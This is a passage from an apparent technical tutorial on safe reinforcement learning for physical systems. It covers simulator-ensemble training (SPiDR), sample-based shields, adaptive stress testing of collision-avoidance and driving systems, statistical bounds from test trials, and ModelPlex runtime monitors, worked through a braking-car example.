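4. The algorithm calculates the variance of these predictions for each component of the state and adds the variances together to get v(s, a).
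5. It records the cost as c(s, a) + λv(s, a), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
6. Any standard algorithm for constrained MDPs then trains the policy on the recorded data.

Suppose five simulators limit the car's deceleration to 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 m/s². After 0.1 seconds of full braking from 20 m/s, they predict speeds from 19.6 down to 19.2 m/s, with a variance of 0.02. If λ is 5, this adds 0.1 to the cost of that step. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² or less, all five simulators predict the same speed and the penalty is zero, so training favours early, gentle braking.

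A simpler option is to train with a smaller budget. On a real race car, As and colleagues tried simulated budgets of 7.5 and 0. The real cost fell but still exceeded the limit. With a budget of 0, training never found a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. A smaller budget also imposes the same extra caution everywhere, including in states where the simulator is accurate. This approach makes more sense when designers can calculate the loss in safety in advance. Rabiei and colleagues give a bound on this loss for a drone trained on a reduced model. If designers can accept a 5 per cent violation probability and calculate a loss of 2 percentage points, they can train for 3 per cent.

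### What SPiDR's guarantee assumes

As and colleagues prove that a policy that solves the penalized problem stays within its budget in the real environment. The theorem uses an ideal penalty, which for each state and action is proportional to the largest Wasserstein distance between the real environment and any of the simulators. It holds if this distance is finite, expected future cost changes at a limited rate from one state to another, and some policy can meet the penalized budget.

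SPiDR uses λv in place of this unknown penalty. A second theorem connects the two under further assumptions:

- The real environment is statistically close to the mixture of simulators, with a divergence of at most ε.
- No simulator is far from that mixture.
- The set of possible states is bounded.
- The simulators' predictions differ by at least a minimum amount in every state and action.

With high probability, the distance to reality is then at most C₁v + C₂ε plus terms that shrink as the ensemble grows. Adding simulators does not remove the C₂ε term. A large enough λ can cover it, because v never falls below a minimum, but designers don't know how large λ must be.

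To choose λ, As and colleagues suggest starting with values that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then test the largest value on the real robot and reduce it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first run is therefore safe only if the initial λ was high enough, and improving performance afterwards requires trials on the real robot.

### Tests on robots and in simulation

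As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and tested them on two machines. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, in five trials per policy. A four-legged Unitree Go1 robot had to follow speed and turning commands, in ten trials per policy. The Go1 incurred a cost whenever a joint moved too close to the end of its range, because its legs could then collide and make it fall.

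SPiDR stayed within budget on both machines. Ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines. The race car also performed its task better with SPiDR, because it drove more slowly and didn't overshoot the target. On the Go1, the two methods earned similar rewards, and the safety results were the same with a different learning algorithm. The trials show clearly that meeting an average budget in simulation isn't enough, but there were too few to establish that SPiDR has a low failure rate.

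RAMU completed 12 ± 4.8 per cent of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of its trials. However, RAMU used its default settings and was trained in a single environment, without domain randomization. As and colleagues think this is the main reason it failed, and suggest that combining RAMU with domain randomization might work better. The result is therefore weak evidence against weighting bad models more heavily.

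In six simulated tasks, the test environments differed from the training environments in features such as mass, friction or the length of a pole. SPiDR met the constraint in all six, while domain randomization and training in a single environment failed to meet it in any. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR in four walking and balancing tasks, but much worse with the race car.

In three of the tasks, As and colleagues also varied the ensemble from 1 to 128 simulators. With eight or more, the policy stayed within budget in all three tasks, and larger ensembles had little effect on reward. Using up to 32 simulators lengthened training only slightly.

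### A shield computed from samples

SPiDR changes what the policy learns but doesn't block a dangerous action when the policy chooses one. The shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues blocks such actions, and its guarantee covers every model in a set estimated from samples. To build this set, they record how often each next state follows a given state and action, then calculate a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence.

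Suppose the car's model has 500 possible transitions, and the designers want 95 per cent confidence that the probability ranges for all of them are correct. Each range can then have at most a 0.01 per cent chance of being wrong. If no skid occurs in 100 samples of an action, the probability of a skid could still be as high as 9.4 per cent. After 1,000 such samples the upper limit is 1 per cent, and after 20,000 it is 0.05 per cent. The shield assumes the most harmful probabilities within these ranges, so it is very restrictive when data are scarce.

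The shield also tracks a risk allowance for the whole run. Suppose the allowance is 5 per cent and an action leads to a slippery stretch with at most 10 per cent probability. The shield can permit the action by setting the later allowance to 32 per cent on the slippery stretch and 2 per cent elsewhere, because 0.1 × 32 + 0.9 × 2 = 5. Each new allowance must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that point. This prevents small permitted risks from adding up to more than the limit for the run, which can happen with Koenighofer and colleagues' probabilistic shield.

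Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. Every shield they could build met the required safety level. The policies earned less reward when samples were few, but came close to the rewards possible with a fully known model when there were many. In a slippery version of Pacman, having few samples made the ranges too wide to build a shield.

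Sampling alone can't prove that a transition is impossible. The designers must either know in advance which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for any that do. With a minimum of 1 per cent, for example, enough samples can rule out an overlooked transition with high confidence, but a real transition with a probability of 0.1 per cent would violate the assumption. The experiments used the same simulator for sampling and testing, so they don't show what happens when the samples come from a different environment.

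### The price of designing for a slippery road

A car travelling at 20 m/s and designed for a deceleration of 8 m/s² starts braking 30 m from the obstacle and stops 5 m short of it. A car designed for 4 m/s² must start braking at 55 m to stop at the same point. If its sensors can detect the obstacle only at 30 m, it must instead drive at no more than √(2 × 4 × 25) = 14.1 m/s, so a kilometre takes 71 seconds instead of 50.

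In return, the car no longer hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s when the road is slippery. But it drives at 14.1 m/s even when the road is dry. If 10 per cent of drives were slippery and the car always knew the grip in advance, it could average 52 seconds per kilometre instead of 71. Not knowing the grip therefore adds 19 seconds per kilometre.

More training doesn't remove this loss in performance. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) consider two environments in which the same state calls for different actions. They prove that a policy that can't distinguish the environments must lose at least half the value of the right choice in one of them, however much data it has.

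Caution affects reward differently from task to task. SPiDR's real race car performed better because it drove more slowly. In a navigation task, however, Han and Feng found that SPiDR sometimes avoided violations by stopping the robot completely. The theorem by As and colleagues doesn't limit the loss of reward, so designers have to measure it for each task.

### Reducing caution as real data arrive

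Han and Feng try to recover some of the lost performance with a policy that starts cautiously and becomes less cautious as the system learns about its environment. A neural network turns recent transitions into a short list of numbers describing the environment, which the policy takes as an extra input. Another network predicts the full distribution of future costs instead of only the average.

A risk level η determines which part of that distribution the system averages over. When η is 0.9, it uses the average of the worst 10 per cent of predicted costs, and when η is 0 it uses the average of all of them. The system lowers η as it collects data and its description of the environment improves. Han and Feng work out a suitable schedule for η in simulation before deployment.

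Their safety theorem requires extra caution to reduce the cost by at least as much as a wrong description could increase it. They prove that a suitable η exists once the system has collected more than a minimum number of samples, so the result doesn't guarantee safety from the first step.

Han and Feng trained each method in 2,048 simulated environments and tested it in 64 new ones, also simulated. The two tasks were PointGoal2, a Safety Gym navigation task, and driving behind a human-driven car.

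| Method | Navigation cost (limit 10) | Navigation reward | Driving cost (limit 20) | Driving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable risk level | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 | 365 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 | 405 |
| Robust training | 24.1 | 12.9 | 27.8 | 366 |
| Single training environment | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 | 284 |

Only the adjustable method met both limits. In the navigation task, its cost stayed below the limit throughout deployment, while a version without the initial caution exceeded it at first. The differences in driving reward are less certain because results varied widely between runs. The robust method was trained against errors in the agent's observations, so its poor results are weak evidence about planning for the worst physical model.

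The method assumes that the real environment lies within the range used in training and doesn't change during deployment. Han and Feng leave a sudden change from dry to icy road to future work. Such a change would be dangerous for a car that had just become less cautious after many kilometres of good grip, especially as gentle braking wouldn't reveal the ice.

### What all the simulators leave out

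Each of these methods starts from a family of models. If no model in the family includes the truck behind the car, varying the brakes between 4 and 8 m/s² can't reveal it, and neither can adding more simulators of the same kind. The simulators' predictions for full braking differ because the simulators have different grip, and they would differ by the same amount whether or not a truck was there. When the car brakes gently, the predictions all match and SPiDR's penalty is zero.

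With the truck 10 m behind, as in the earlier example, braking at only 4 m/s² still leads to a rear-end collision after 2.7 seconds, at a closing speed of 5.7 m/s. Designing for the most slippery road in the set doesn't prevent it.

The other methods have the same limit. The worst case in a robust constrained MDP is the worst model in the set, and none of those models has a truck. RAMU can increase the weight of a model only if the original distribution includes it. A shield computed from samples can't assign a probability to a collision that its states don't describe. SPiDR's second theorem excludes such cases by assumption, because its measure of divergence is infinite if something possible in reality has zero probability in the simulators.

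The simulated race car is a partial counterexample. None of its training simulators included tyre forces, yet As and colleagues found that SPiDR stayed within budget in a test simulator that did. This is probably because the training simulators disagreed most when the car drove aggressively, which is also when tyre forces matter most. The penalty on disagreement would then have discouraged aggressive driving even though no training simulator modelled tyre forces. As and colleagues measured a similar pattern in a pole-balancing task, where disagreement generally increased with the strength of the motor command.

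Disagreement can therefore protect against a missing feature if that feature matters in the same states as the features the designers varied. Tyre forces probably meet this condition, but a truck doesn't, because it can be close behind whether the road is wet or dry. To prepare the policy for the truck, designers have to put one in the simulator and vary its distance, speed and reaction time. They also have to check the cost separately in the episodes with a close truck, because the average over all episodes could be low even if every episode with a close truck ended in a collision.

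## Searching for failures before deployment

Training on many simulated roads doesn't prepare a policy for a condition that none of them contains. Before deployment, engineers can look for such conditions by running tests that violate their listed assumptions, or by using an algorithm to search for harmful combinations of conditions that nobody thought of. They also have to decide how much to conclude if the tests find no failures.

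### Turning assumptions into test cases

Seven of the ten rows in the braking car's assumption table describe physical conditions that a tester can change: braking strength, brake delay, heat from earlier stops, slope, sensor error, a moving obstacle and a following vehicle. The other three affect how to run the tests. Testers should combine conditions because hazards may coincide, repeat the tests over the years because cars wear, and record impact speeds as well as the number of collisions because some collisions do more harm than others.

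For each physical condition, the tester chooses a few values that the model rules out. Seven conditions form 21 pairs, and three values per condition give nine combinations per pair, so testing them all takes 189 simulated drives. The table shows four of these combinations. In each, the car starts braking fully at 20 m/s, 30 m from the obstacle, and avoids a collision under either violation alone but not under both.

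| Two violations | Each alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes give 7 m/s²; brakes act 0.1 s late | Stops in 28.6 m; stops in 27 m | Hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s |
| Brakes give 7 m/s²; road slopes down by 5 per cent | Stops in 28.6 m; stops in 26.6 m | Hits the obstacle at 3.1 m/s |
| Distance reads 2 m too long; brakes act 0.2 s late | Stops 3 m short; stops 1 m short | Hits the obstacle at 4 m/s |
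| Rain cuts the car's braking to 7 m/s² and a truck's from 3 to 2.5 m/s²; a truck follows 65 m behind | Car stops 1.4 m short; truck stops 3.3 m behind the car | Truck hits the stopped car at 5.7 m/s |

In the last row, rain lengthens the truck's stopping distance as well as the car's. Detecting this requires a test with a truck on a wet road.

Listing every combination soon becomes impossible when conditions change during a drive. A sensor error that can take five values at each of 25 time steps has about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible sequences, so testers need an algorithm that concentrates on the dangerous sequences.

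### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, which dates from 2015, uses reinforcement learning to find failures in another system. The system under test stays fixed while a second learning agent, the adversary, controls its surroundings. For the braking car, the procedure would have five steps.

1. The engineers list the disturbances that can occur during a drive, such as sensor errors and changes in grip, and give each a probability distribution.
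2. At each time step, the adversary chooses the disturbances. These are its actions.
3. The simulator applies them, lets the car respond, and reports how probable the disturbances were and whether the car has crashed.
4. The adversary receives a reward and adjusts its choices.
5. After many drives, the algorithm returns the sequence of disturbances with the highest total reward.

The reward makes the adversary look for failures first and for likely failures second. In the version by Lee and colleagues, the adversary receives a fixed bonus if a run ends in failure. If the run ends safely, it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, which is how far the system stayed from failure. The penalty is smaller for nearer misses, so it guides the search even before any failure has been found. At every step before the end of the run, the reward is log p, where p is the probability of the chosen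 disturbance.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If a crash requires two independent disturbances, each with probability 0.1, their rewards add up to −4.6, the logarithm of 0.01. A crash where one of the two has probability 0.01 instead totals −6.9, so the adversary gets a higher reward for the first crash. Without the log-probability term, it might find only implausible crashes, such as one caused by an oncoming car swerving into the lane at the last moment. For continuous disturbances, p is a probability density, so the total ranks failures but doesn't give their probability.

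Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as compiled software whose internal state they couldn't read. Their adversary therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same encounter, so they could replay any failure. The adversary used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible seed sequences and runs more simulations on branches that have scored well, while still trying new ones.

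In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) apply the method to a car approaching a crosswalk, where the adversary controls both the pedestrian's movement and the car's sensor noise. They point out that the most likely failure sets an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. This limit applies to each failure separately, so many unlikely failures could still add up to a large risk. It also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues warn that the algorithm can settle on a local optimum. The method also needs accurate models of everyone in the scene.

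### Near-collisions between two aircraft

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters with a prototype of ACAS X and found near mid-air collisions in 18, in addition to those in the three-aircraft test. In the other 82, the search may have missed a failure, or none may have been possible. In a separate comparison, plain random sampling found no near mid-air collisions when given the same computing time as the adversary.

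Few of the failures had a single cause. In one encounter, the two aircraft were turning towards each other, which left less time to avoid a collision. One of them also changed its vertical speed twice just before its first advisory, and the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds its pilot took to respond. When the pilot began the advised climb, that aircraft was below the other and climbed towards it. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the pilot again took too long to respond, and the near-collision occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. Testing only late responses or only turns could have missed this failure.

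In other failures, pilots moved against an advisory before obeying it, or accelerated suddenly towards an aircraft they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues considered these cases extremely rare in practice. Alerting earlier would prevent some of them but would also increase unnecessary alerts. Designers can weigh the specific cases the search found against that increase.

### Comparing a new system with the old one

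A new system can be safer overall than the one it replaces and still fail where the old one succeeded. Differential adaptive stress testing searches for these cases by running two simulators with the same random seeds, one containing the new system and the other the old. The adversary receives a bonus when the new system fails and an equal penalty when the old one does.

Lee and colleagues compared a later ACAS X prototype with TCAS. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 led to a near-collision with ACAS X. In some, TCAS avoided the near-collision because it alerted the pilots earlier. ACAS X alerts later to reduce unnecessary warnings, which leaves pilots less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

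The reverse search, for TCAS failures that ACAS X avoided, found 39 paths. Several paths can be variations of one failure, so it is more informative to compare the number of encounters they came from, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. This agrees with other studies that found ACAS X safer overall, but neither search estimates how often such failures happen in real traffic.

### Searches on driving systems and robots since 2025

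Most early searches for failures in self-driving vehicles tested simple academic driver models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulations, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. With ordinary random noise, a standard academic driver model crashed in 40 per cent of runs, while the commercial planner crashed in none of its 2,000 runs.

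Adaptive stress testing then produced collisions in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. Most resulted from similar patterns of noise, a problem known as mode collapse. A second method repeatedly generates noise sequences, keeps the 30 per cent that bring the truck closest to the other vehicle, and trains a new generator on them. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and far more probable under the noise model. In four of the nine, avoiding the collision would have required more braking than the truck could deliver. The other five were failures of the planner.

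Quality-diversity algorithms address mode collapse by dividing possible outcomes into cells and keeping the worst case found in each. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park, 2025) used one to design terrain for a simulated two-legged robot with a learned controller. Each cell represented a different mixture of problems, such as stumbling, hard footfalls and turning errors. The search produced 930 terrains, one of which revealed that the robot consistently drifted to one side on a narrow platform, but only at a particular platform width. Tests on ordinary stairs and slopes could easily have missed this.

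Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues describe an experiment from *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) in which 100 volunteers tried to make a four-legged robot fail by pushing it and overriding its speed commands. Learned attacks found weaknesses more efficiently than the volunteers did. Shi, Zhang and colleagues also showed that even small disturbances, applied in the right sequence, can defeat controllers that researchers considered robust.

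Searches also work on robot arms that follow written instructions. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied lighting, colours and the positions of objects and the camera. One policy succeeded in 98.4 per cent of attempts on the standard simulated tasks but only 38 per cent in difficult scenes the search found. After the policy trained on its own successes in other such scenes, its success rate rose to 82 per cent in the difficult scenes and fell to 95.6 per cent on the standard tasks.

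The 38 per cent figure doesn't predict the success rate in an ordinary kitchen, because the search selected scenes where the policy often failed. The search excluded scenes where all four attempts failed, since these might be impossible. When Zhao and colleagues instead sampled scenes evenly across the whole permitted range, they found no useful scenes for one of the other policies, because it never had both successes and failures in the same scene.

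Simulation time limits all of these searches. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) ranks situations by predicted risk and tests the riskiest, which raised the failure rate by 129 per cent over random testing across two driving systems. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of full simulations by training a second model on the log of the agent's training. This model predicts how an episode would unfold from a given starting condition, and only the starting conditions predicted to be most dangerous are run in the real simulator. With the same number of simulator runs, the best version found more new failures than the strongest alternative: 29 per cent more for a parking agent, 22 per cent more for a humanoid and 79 per cent more for a small self-driving car.

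Xu and colleagues also found that failure records go out of date as an agent learns. When they reran 4,547 starting conditions from the parking agent's log with the finished agent, 71 recorded failures became successes and 20 recorded successes became failures. Engineers therefore need to repeat old tests on the version they intend to deploy, including those that earlier versions passed.

### Testing outside the training simulator

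A search can combine only the disturbances in its simulator. Lee and colleagues' simulated pilots always obeyed an advisory after a delay, so the search could not have reproduced the Überlingen collision. Warner and colleagues varied only the perceived position of one vehicle. The model by Xu and colleagues learns from simulated episodes, so it also misses whatever the simulator leaves out.

One remedy is to test the policy in a second simulator that includes effects the training simulator lacks. For example, As and colleagues trained a race car in a simulator without tyre forces and tested it in one with them. The second simulator can be slower and more detailed, because testing takes far fewer runs than training. For the braking car, it could add brake temperature, hydraulic delay, slopes and following traffic. The policy must run unchanged in the second simulator, since retraining it would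 produce a different policy.

A second simulator can also expose false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that searching with several simulators finds more failures that the simulators agree on. It recommends checking every reported failure in a second simulator. One of the simulators it used, Udacity, produced false alarms during the search.

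A failure that appears in only one simulator may still be real. If the car crashes only in the simulator with brake heating, the cause may be a programming error or the heating itself, which the training simulator lacked. Measuring the car's actual brakes after ten hard stops would show which. Agreement between simulators can also mislead, because two simulators that both leave out a truck will both show the car stopping safely.

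Tests on real machines can reveal effects that no simulator includes. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), a learned controller for Digit, a two-legged robot, failed outright at walking backwards on the real robot, which was also the motion where the simulator and the robot differed most.

Katz and colleagues describe a similar role for flight tests of ACAS X. During development, the team flew 279 scripted encounters, which exposed performance problems and provided data for correcting the simulations. Pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months, which showed that its traffic alerts and aircraft tracking still needed changes. Because the scripted flights had to keep the aircraft safely apart, the team could use them to check the simulator's assumptions but not to test the most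 dangerous encounters directly.

### Finding blind spots with human feedback

A person watching a real test may notice something that the policy can't represent. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without ambulances. To the car, a road with an ambulance looks the same as one without, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. The paper defines a simulator state as a blind spot if the policy's action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks like that state to the agent.

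For the braking car, one such state is a speed of 20 m/s and a distance of 30 m. Full braking is acceptable if the road behind is clear but dangerous if a truck is following closely. If a safety driver sees the truck and takes over, that shows the state is a blind spot, but even a hundred uneventful stops from it would not show that it is safe, because the road behind may have been clear each time.

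Ramakrishnan and colleagues compare two ways of collecting this information. With corrections, the agent acts and a person interrupts when an action is unacceptable. With demonstrations, the person performs the task and the agent notes where it would have acted differently. A difference doesn't always indicate a mistake, because both actions may be acceptable. The method estimates how reliable the resulting labels are, combines the labels for each state, and trains a classifier to predict blind spots in states that nobody has labelled. The agent can then ask for help when it reaches a predicted blind spot.

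The method was tested in two simple games, with a computer program in place of the person. In a version of *Flappy Bird*, flying high was dangerous near copper pipes, but the agent couldn't tell copper from steel. The table shows results when the program flagged only serious mistakes.

| When the agent asks for help | Average reward | Share of steps with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
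| Always | 12.7 | 100% |
| Blind spots learned from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Blind spots learned from demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Blind spots learned from demonstrations, with harmless differences removed | −373 | 5% |

Corrections prevented only part of the loss, but they worked best because they came from states the agent reached. A good demonstrator stays away from danger, so demonstrations contain little information about the states where the agent goes wrong. Once the program had marked the harmless differences as safe, the agent rarely asked for help and did worse than an agent that never asked.

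The classifier also assumes that blind spots are linked to something the agent can observe. If trucks follow closely mainly on fast roads, the car's own speed is a useful clue. If close-following trucks are equally common everywhere, the classifier can't separate dangerous stops from safe ones, and the car needs a rear sensor. More recent failure predictors, such as the one by Xu and colleagues, learn from simulated episodes instead of human feedback. This gives them much more data, but the data can't reveal a feature missing from the simulator.

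### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring.

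| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large n, the bound is close to the 3/n rule used earlier, but for five trials the rule gives 60 per cent and the bound is 45. Robot experiments often have very few trials. SPiDR had ten hardware runs on the legged robot and five on the race car, so even if every run was clean, the bounds would be 26 and 45 per cent.

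The commercial truck planner's 2,000 runs without a collision rule out a collision rate above 0.15 per cent under the simulated noise. A fleet that met 1,000 such cut-ins a day with equally poor sensing could still have one or two collisions a day. A search can therefore find collisions where random testing found none, without either result being wrong.

Runs from a search can't go directly into the formula, because the adversary chooses dangerous conditions more often than they occur naturally. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each run. If 10 per cent of real drives are wet but half the test drives are, each wet failure counts as 0.1/0.5, or one-fifth of a failure, and each dry failure counts as 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. This matters for very rare events because, as Katz and colleagues note, estimating a near-collision probability of one in a billion by plain simulation takes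 billions of encounters.

If one trial fails, engineers need about 4,750 trials instead of 3,000 to show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. If they retrain the policy to fix that failure, they must start counting again because the earlier trials tested a different policy.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose a team drives 300 times on each of ten days, and the weather stays the same all day. The team has 3,000 drives but only ten samples of weather. If the car fails in one kind of weather and works in every other, ten days without a failure show only that this weather occurs on fewer than 26 per cent of days.

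Even 3,000 independent trials support the 0.1 per cent bound only for conditions like those in the test. If nobody drove behind the car during testing, but in use a truck is close enough to hit it on 2 per cent of full stops, the collision rate could be 2 per cent, 20 times the bound. In realistic traffic, about 60 of the 3,000 test stops would involve a close truck, so testing would probably reveal a failure that happens whenever a truck is close. But even if none of those 60 stops caused a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate for stops with a close truck would still be 4.9 per cent. Engineers should therefore report the number of trials for each important condition and pair of conditions, as well as the total.

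## Detecting at run time that an assumption has failed

Good test results don't carry over to new conditions, so a deployed controller needs a way to detect that conditions have changed. The usual method is to predict the next sensor readings from the model and compare them with the actual readings. If they differ by more than noise can explain, the model no longer fits and guarantees based on it no longer apply.

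Checking only the safety condition detects the failure too late. If the condition is that the car has not hit the obstacle, the first alarm comes at the impact. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, also reject checking the proof's invariant, for the same reason. For the braking car, the invariant is that the stopping distance is no longer than the remaining gap, and once that is false, full braking can't prevent a collision.

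### Deriving the checks from a proof

ModelPlex, included in KeYmaera X, turns a verified model into arithmetic checks that run during operation. It starts from a theorem of the form `Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe` and takes four steps.

1. It replaces the statement about every run of the model with a question about a single run: could the model have produced the new readings, starting from the previous ones?
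2. It reduces this question to one control cycle, because the check will run again in each cycle.
3. It turns the controller's conditions into inequalities and replaces the equations of motion with their solution.
4. It proves in advance everything that holds for all readings. The remaining arithmetic depends on the actual readings and becomes the monitor.

Before the actuators carry out the policy's chosen action, a *controller monitor* checks that the verified model allows it. One cycle later, a *model monitor* checks that the model could have produced the observed change of state. KeYmaera X proves each simplification used to reduce these checks to arithmetic, so any transition that passes the arithmetic fits the model. Mitsch and Platzer also prove that if a system starts in a permitted state and every consecutive pair of readings passes the model monitor, every recorded state is safe.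 The arithmetic may be stricter than the model, which can cause false alarms but doesn't weaken this guarantee.

The checks take little computation. For a water tank whose controller must prevent overflow, the model monitor contains 58 arithmetic and logical operators and the controller monitor contains 12. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs to the machine code and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical environment matches the model, which the monitors check as the robot runs.

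A controller monitor needs only the policy's inputs and outputs, so it also works for a neural network. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a small example in which the controller sets a car's velocity v directly. The main condition is p + Tv > 0, where p is the car's position and T is the length of a control cycle. If p is 1 m and T is 0.1 seconds, a velocity of −8 m/s passes because p + Tv is 0.2 m, while −12 m/s fails because it is −0.2 m.

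### One passing and one failing transition

Fulton and Platzer write out both monitors for a car on a straight line that can either accelerate at a fixed rate A or coast. The controller monitor requires the chosen acceleration a to be A or 0, and the controller must leave the position p and speed v unchanged. If p′ and v′ are the position and speed after t seconds, with t ≥ 0, the model monitor is

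(a = A and v′ = v + At and p′ = p + vt + At²/2)

or (a = 0 and v′ = v and p′ = p + vt).

Suppose A is 2 m/s² and the car starts at position 0 with a speed of 10 m/s. The policy's action is to accelerate for one second.

- **Passing:** the car reaches 12 m/s and position 11 m. Both numbers match the first line, so the monitor returns true.
- **Failing:** the car reaches 11 m/s and position 10.5 m, perhaps because its wheels are slipping. The first line requires 12 m/s and 11 m, and the second requires a = 0, so the monitor returns false.

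The theorem behind this monitor guarantees only that the car never rolls backwards. In the failing case the car is still moving forwards at 11 m/s, so the alarm means the proof no longer applies, not that the car is unsafe.

Fulton and Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* gives the monitors for a car that must stop before a fixed obstacle. Their model adds an unknown disturbance, within set limits, to the car's acceleration. If the model assumes braking of 8 m/s² and the disturbance can reduce this by at most 1.33 m/s², the controller monitor permits braking at 20 m/s only if the obstacle is more than 30 m away. After 0.1 seconds of full braking, the model monitor requires a speed of at most 19.33 m/s. If the road allows braking of only 4 m/s², the car is still travelling at 19.6 m/s, so the monitor returns false. It would also return false if the obstacle moved.

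### An alarm that comes one cycle late

Mitsch and Platzer simulated the water tank with a controller that ran every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the controller chose an inflow that would have overfilled the tank, and the controller monitor rejected it before the valve moved. At 12 seconds an unmodelled inflow began, adding 0.05 units per second to a tank with a maximum level of 1. The controller monitor raised no alarm because every command was permitted. The model monitor raised one at 14 seconds, when the level was already 0.1 units above the model's prediction. The tank didn't overflow, but only because the disturbance was small.

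They propose a third check, the *prediction monitor*, to allow for this delay. It tests whether the system would still satisfy its invariant after the next cycle if the motion departed from the model by up to a stated amount. Suppose the braking car has a 0.1-second cycle and its brakes might deliver 4 m/s² instead of 8 during one cycle. The car would then travel 1.98 m in that cycle and slow to 19.6 m/s, from which it needs another 24.01 m to stop at full braking. The prediction monitor would therefore require full braking to start at 26 m instead of 25.

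That extra metre is enough for a patch of ice that the car crosses in a tenth of a second. If the road stays slippery, the metre is too short because the fallback controller can't brake any harder, so the designers have to prove that controller safe assuming braking of 4 m/s² from the start.

### Noise, delay and false alarms

The straight-line monitor tests for exact equality, so a reading of 11.99 m/s instead of 12 would set it off. Any real monitor needs a tolerance, which determines how many alarms are false and how late the true ones come.

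Suppose the braking car commands a deceleration of 8 m/s² but the road allows only 4. The car reads its speed every 0.1 seconds, and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. In one step, the model predicts that the car will slow by 0.8 m/s, but it slows by only 0.4 m/s, a deviation of 0.4 m/s. The designers set the alarm threshold at half of this deviation, 0.2 m/s in either direction.

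The difference between two readings contains two errors, so its standard deviation is 0.1 × √2 = 0.14 m/s. On a dry road, noise alone exceeds the threshold on about 16 per cent of steps. An ordinary stop from 20 m/s lasts 25 steps and would produce about four false alarms. If one stop in ten were on a slippery road, about 60 per cent of the alarms on the first step would be false.

Comparing readings taken further apart in time makes the deviation easier to detect, because the deviation grows with time and the noise doesn't. In the table, the threshold is always half the expected deviation.

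| Time between readings | Expected deviation | False alarms per check | Distance travelled on the slippery road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.4 m/s | 16% | 2.0 m |
| 0.2 s | 0.8 m/s | 0.5% | 3.9 m |
| 0.3 s | 1.2 m/s | 0.002% | 5.8 m |
| 0.4 s | 1.6 m/s | 1 in 65 million | 7.7 m |

With the 0.4-second check, false alarms almost disappear. But when the alarm comes, the car is 22.3 m from the obstacle and moving at 18.4 m/s, and it needs 42.3 m to stop.

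Smaller faults take longer to detect. Brakes that deliver 6.5 m/s² are just weak enough to cause a collision from 30 m. To detect them with equally few false alarms, the car would have to compare speed readings taken 1.07 seconds apart, and it travels 17.6 m in that time. A wheel sensor can also make weak braking look strong, because wheels that slip under braking turn too slowly for the car's speed.

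### Testing the brakes while there is still room

The car on the slippery road needed 50 m to stop, but the first evidence of low friction appeared only when it began braking with 30 m left, so even a perfect sensor wouldn't have saved it. Braking gently earlier would not have revealed the low friction.

The car would therefore have to test its brakes by braking hard while at least 50 m remain. If the deceleration is only 4 m/s², it keeps braking and stops at the obstacle. If the road is dry, it can release the brakes after 0.4 seconds, having lost 3.2 m/s. The test is unpleasant for passengers and brings a truck behind the car closer.

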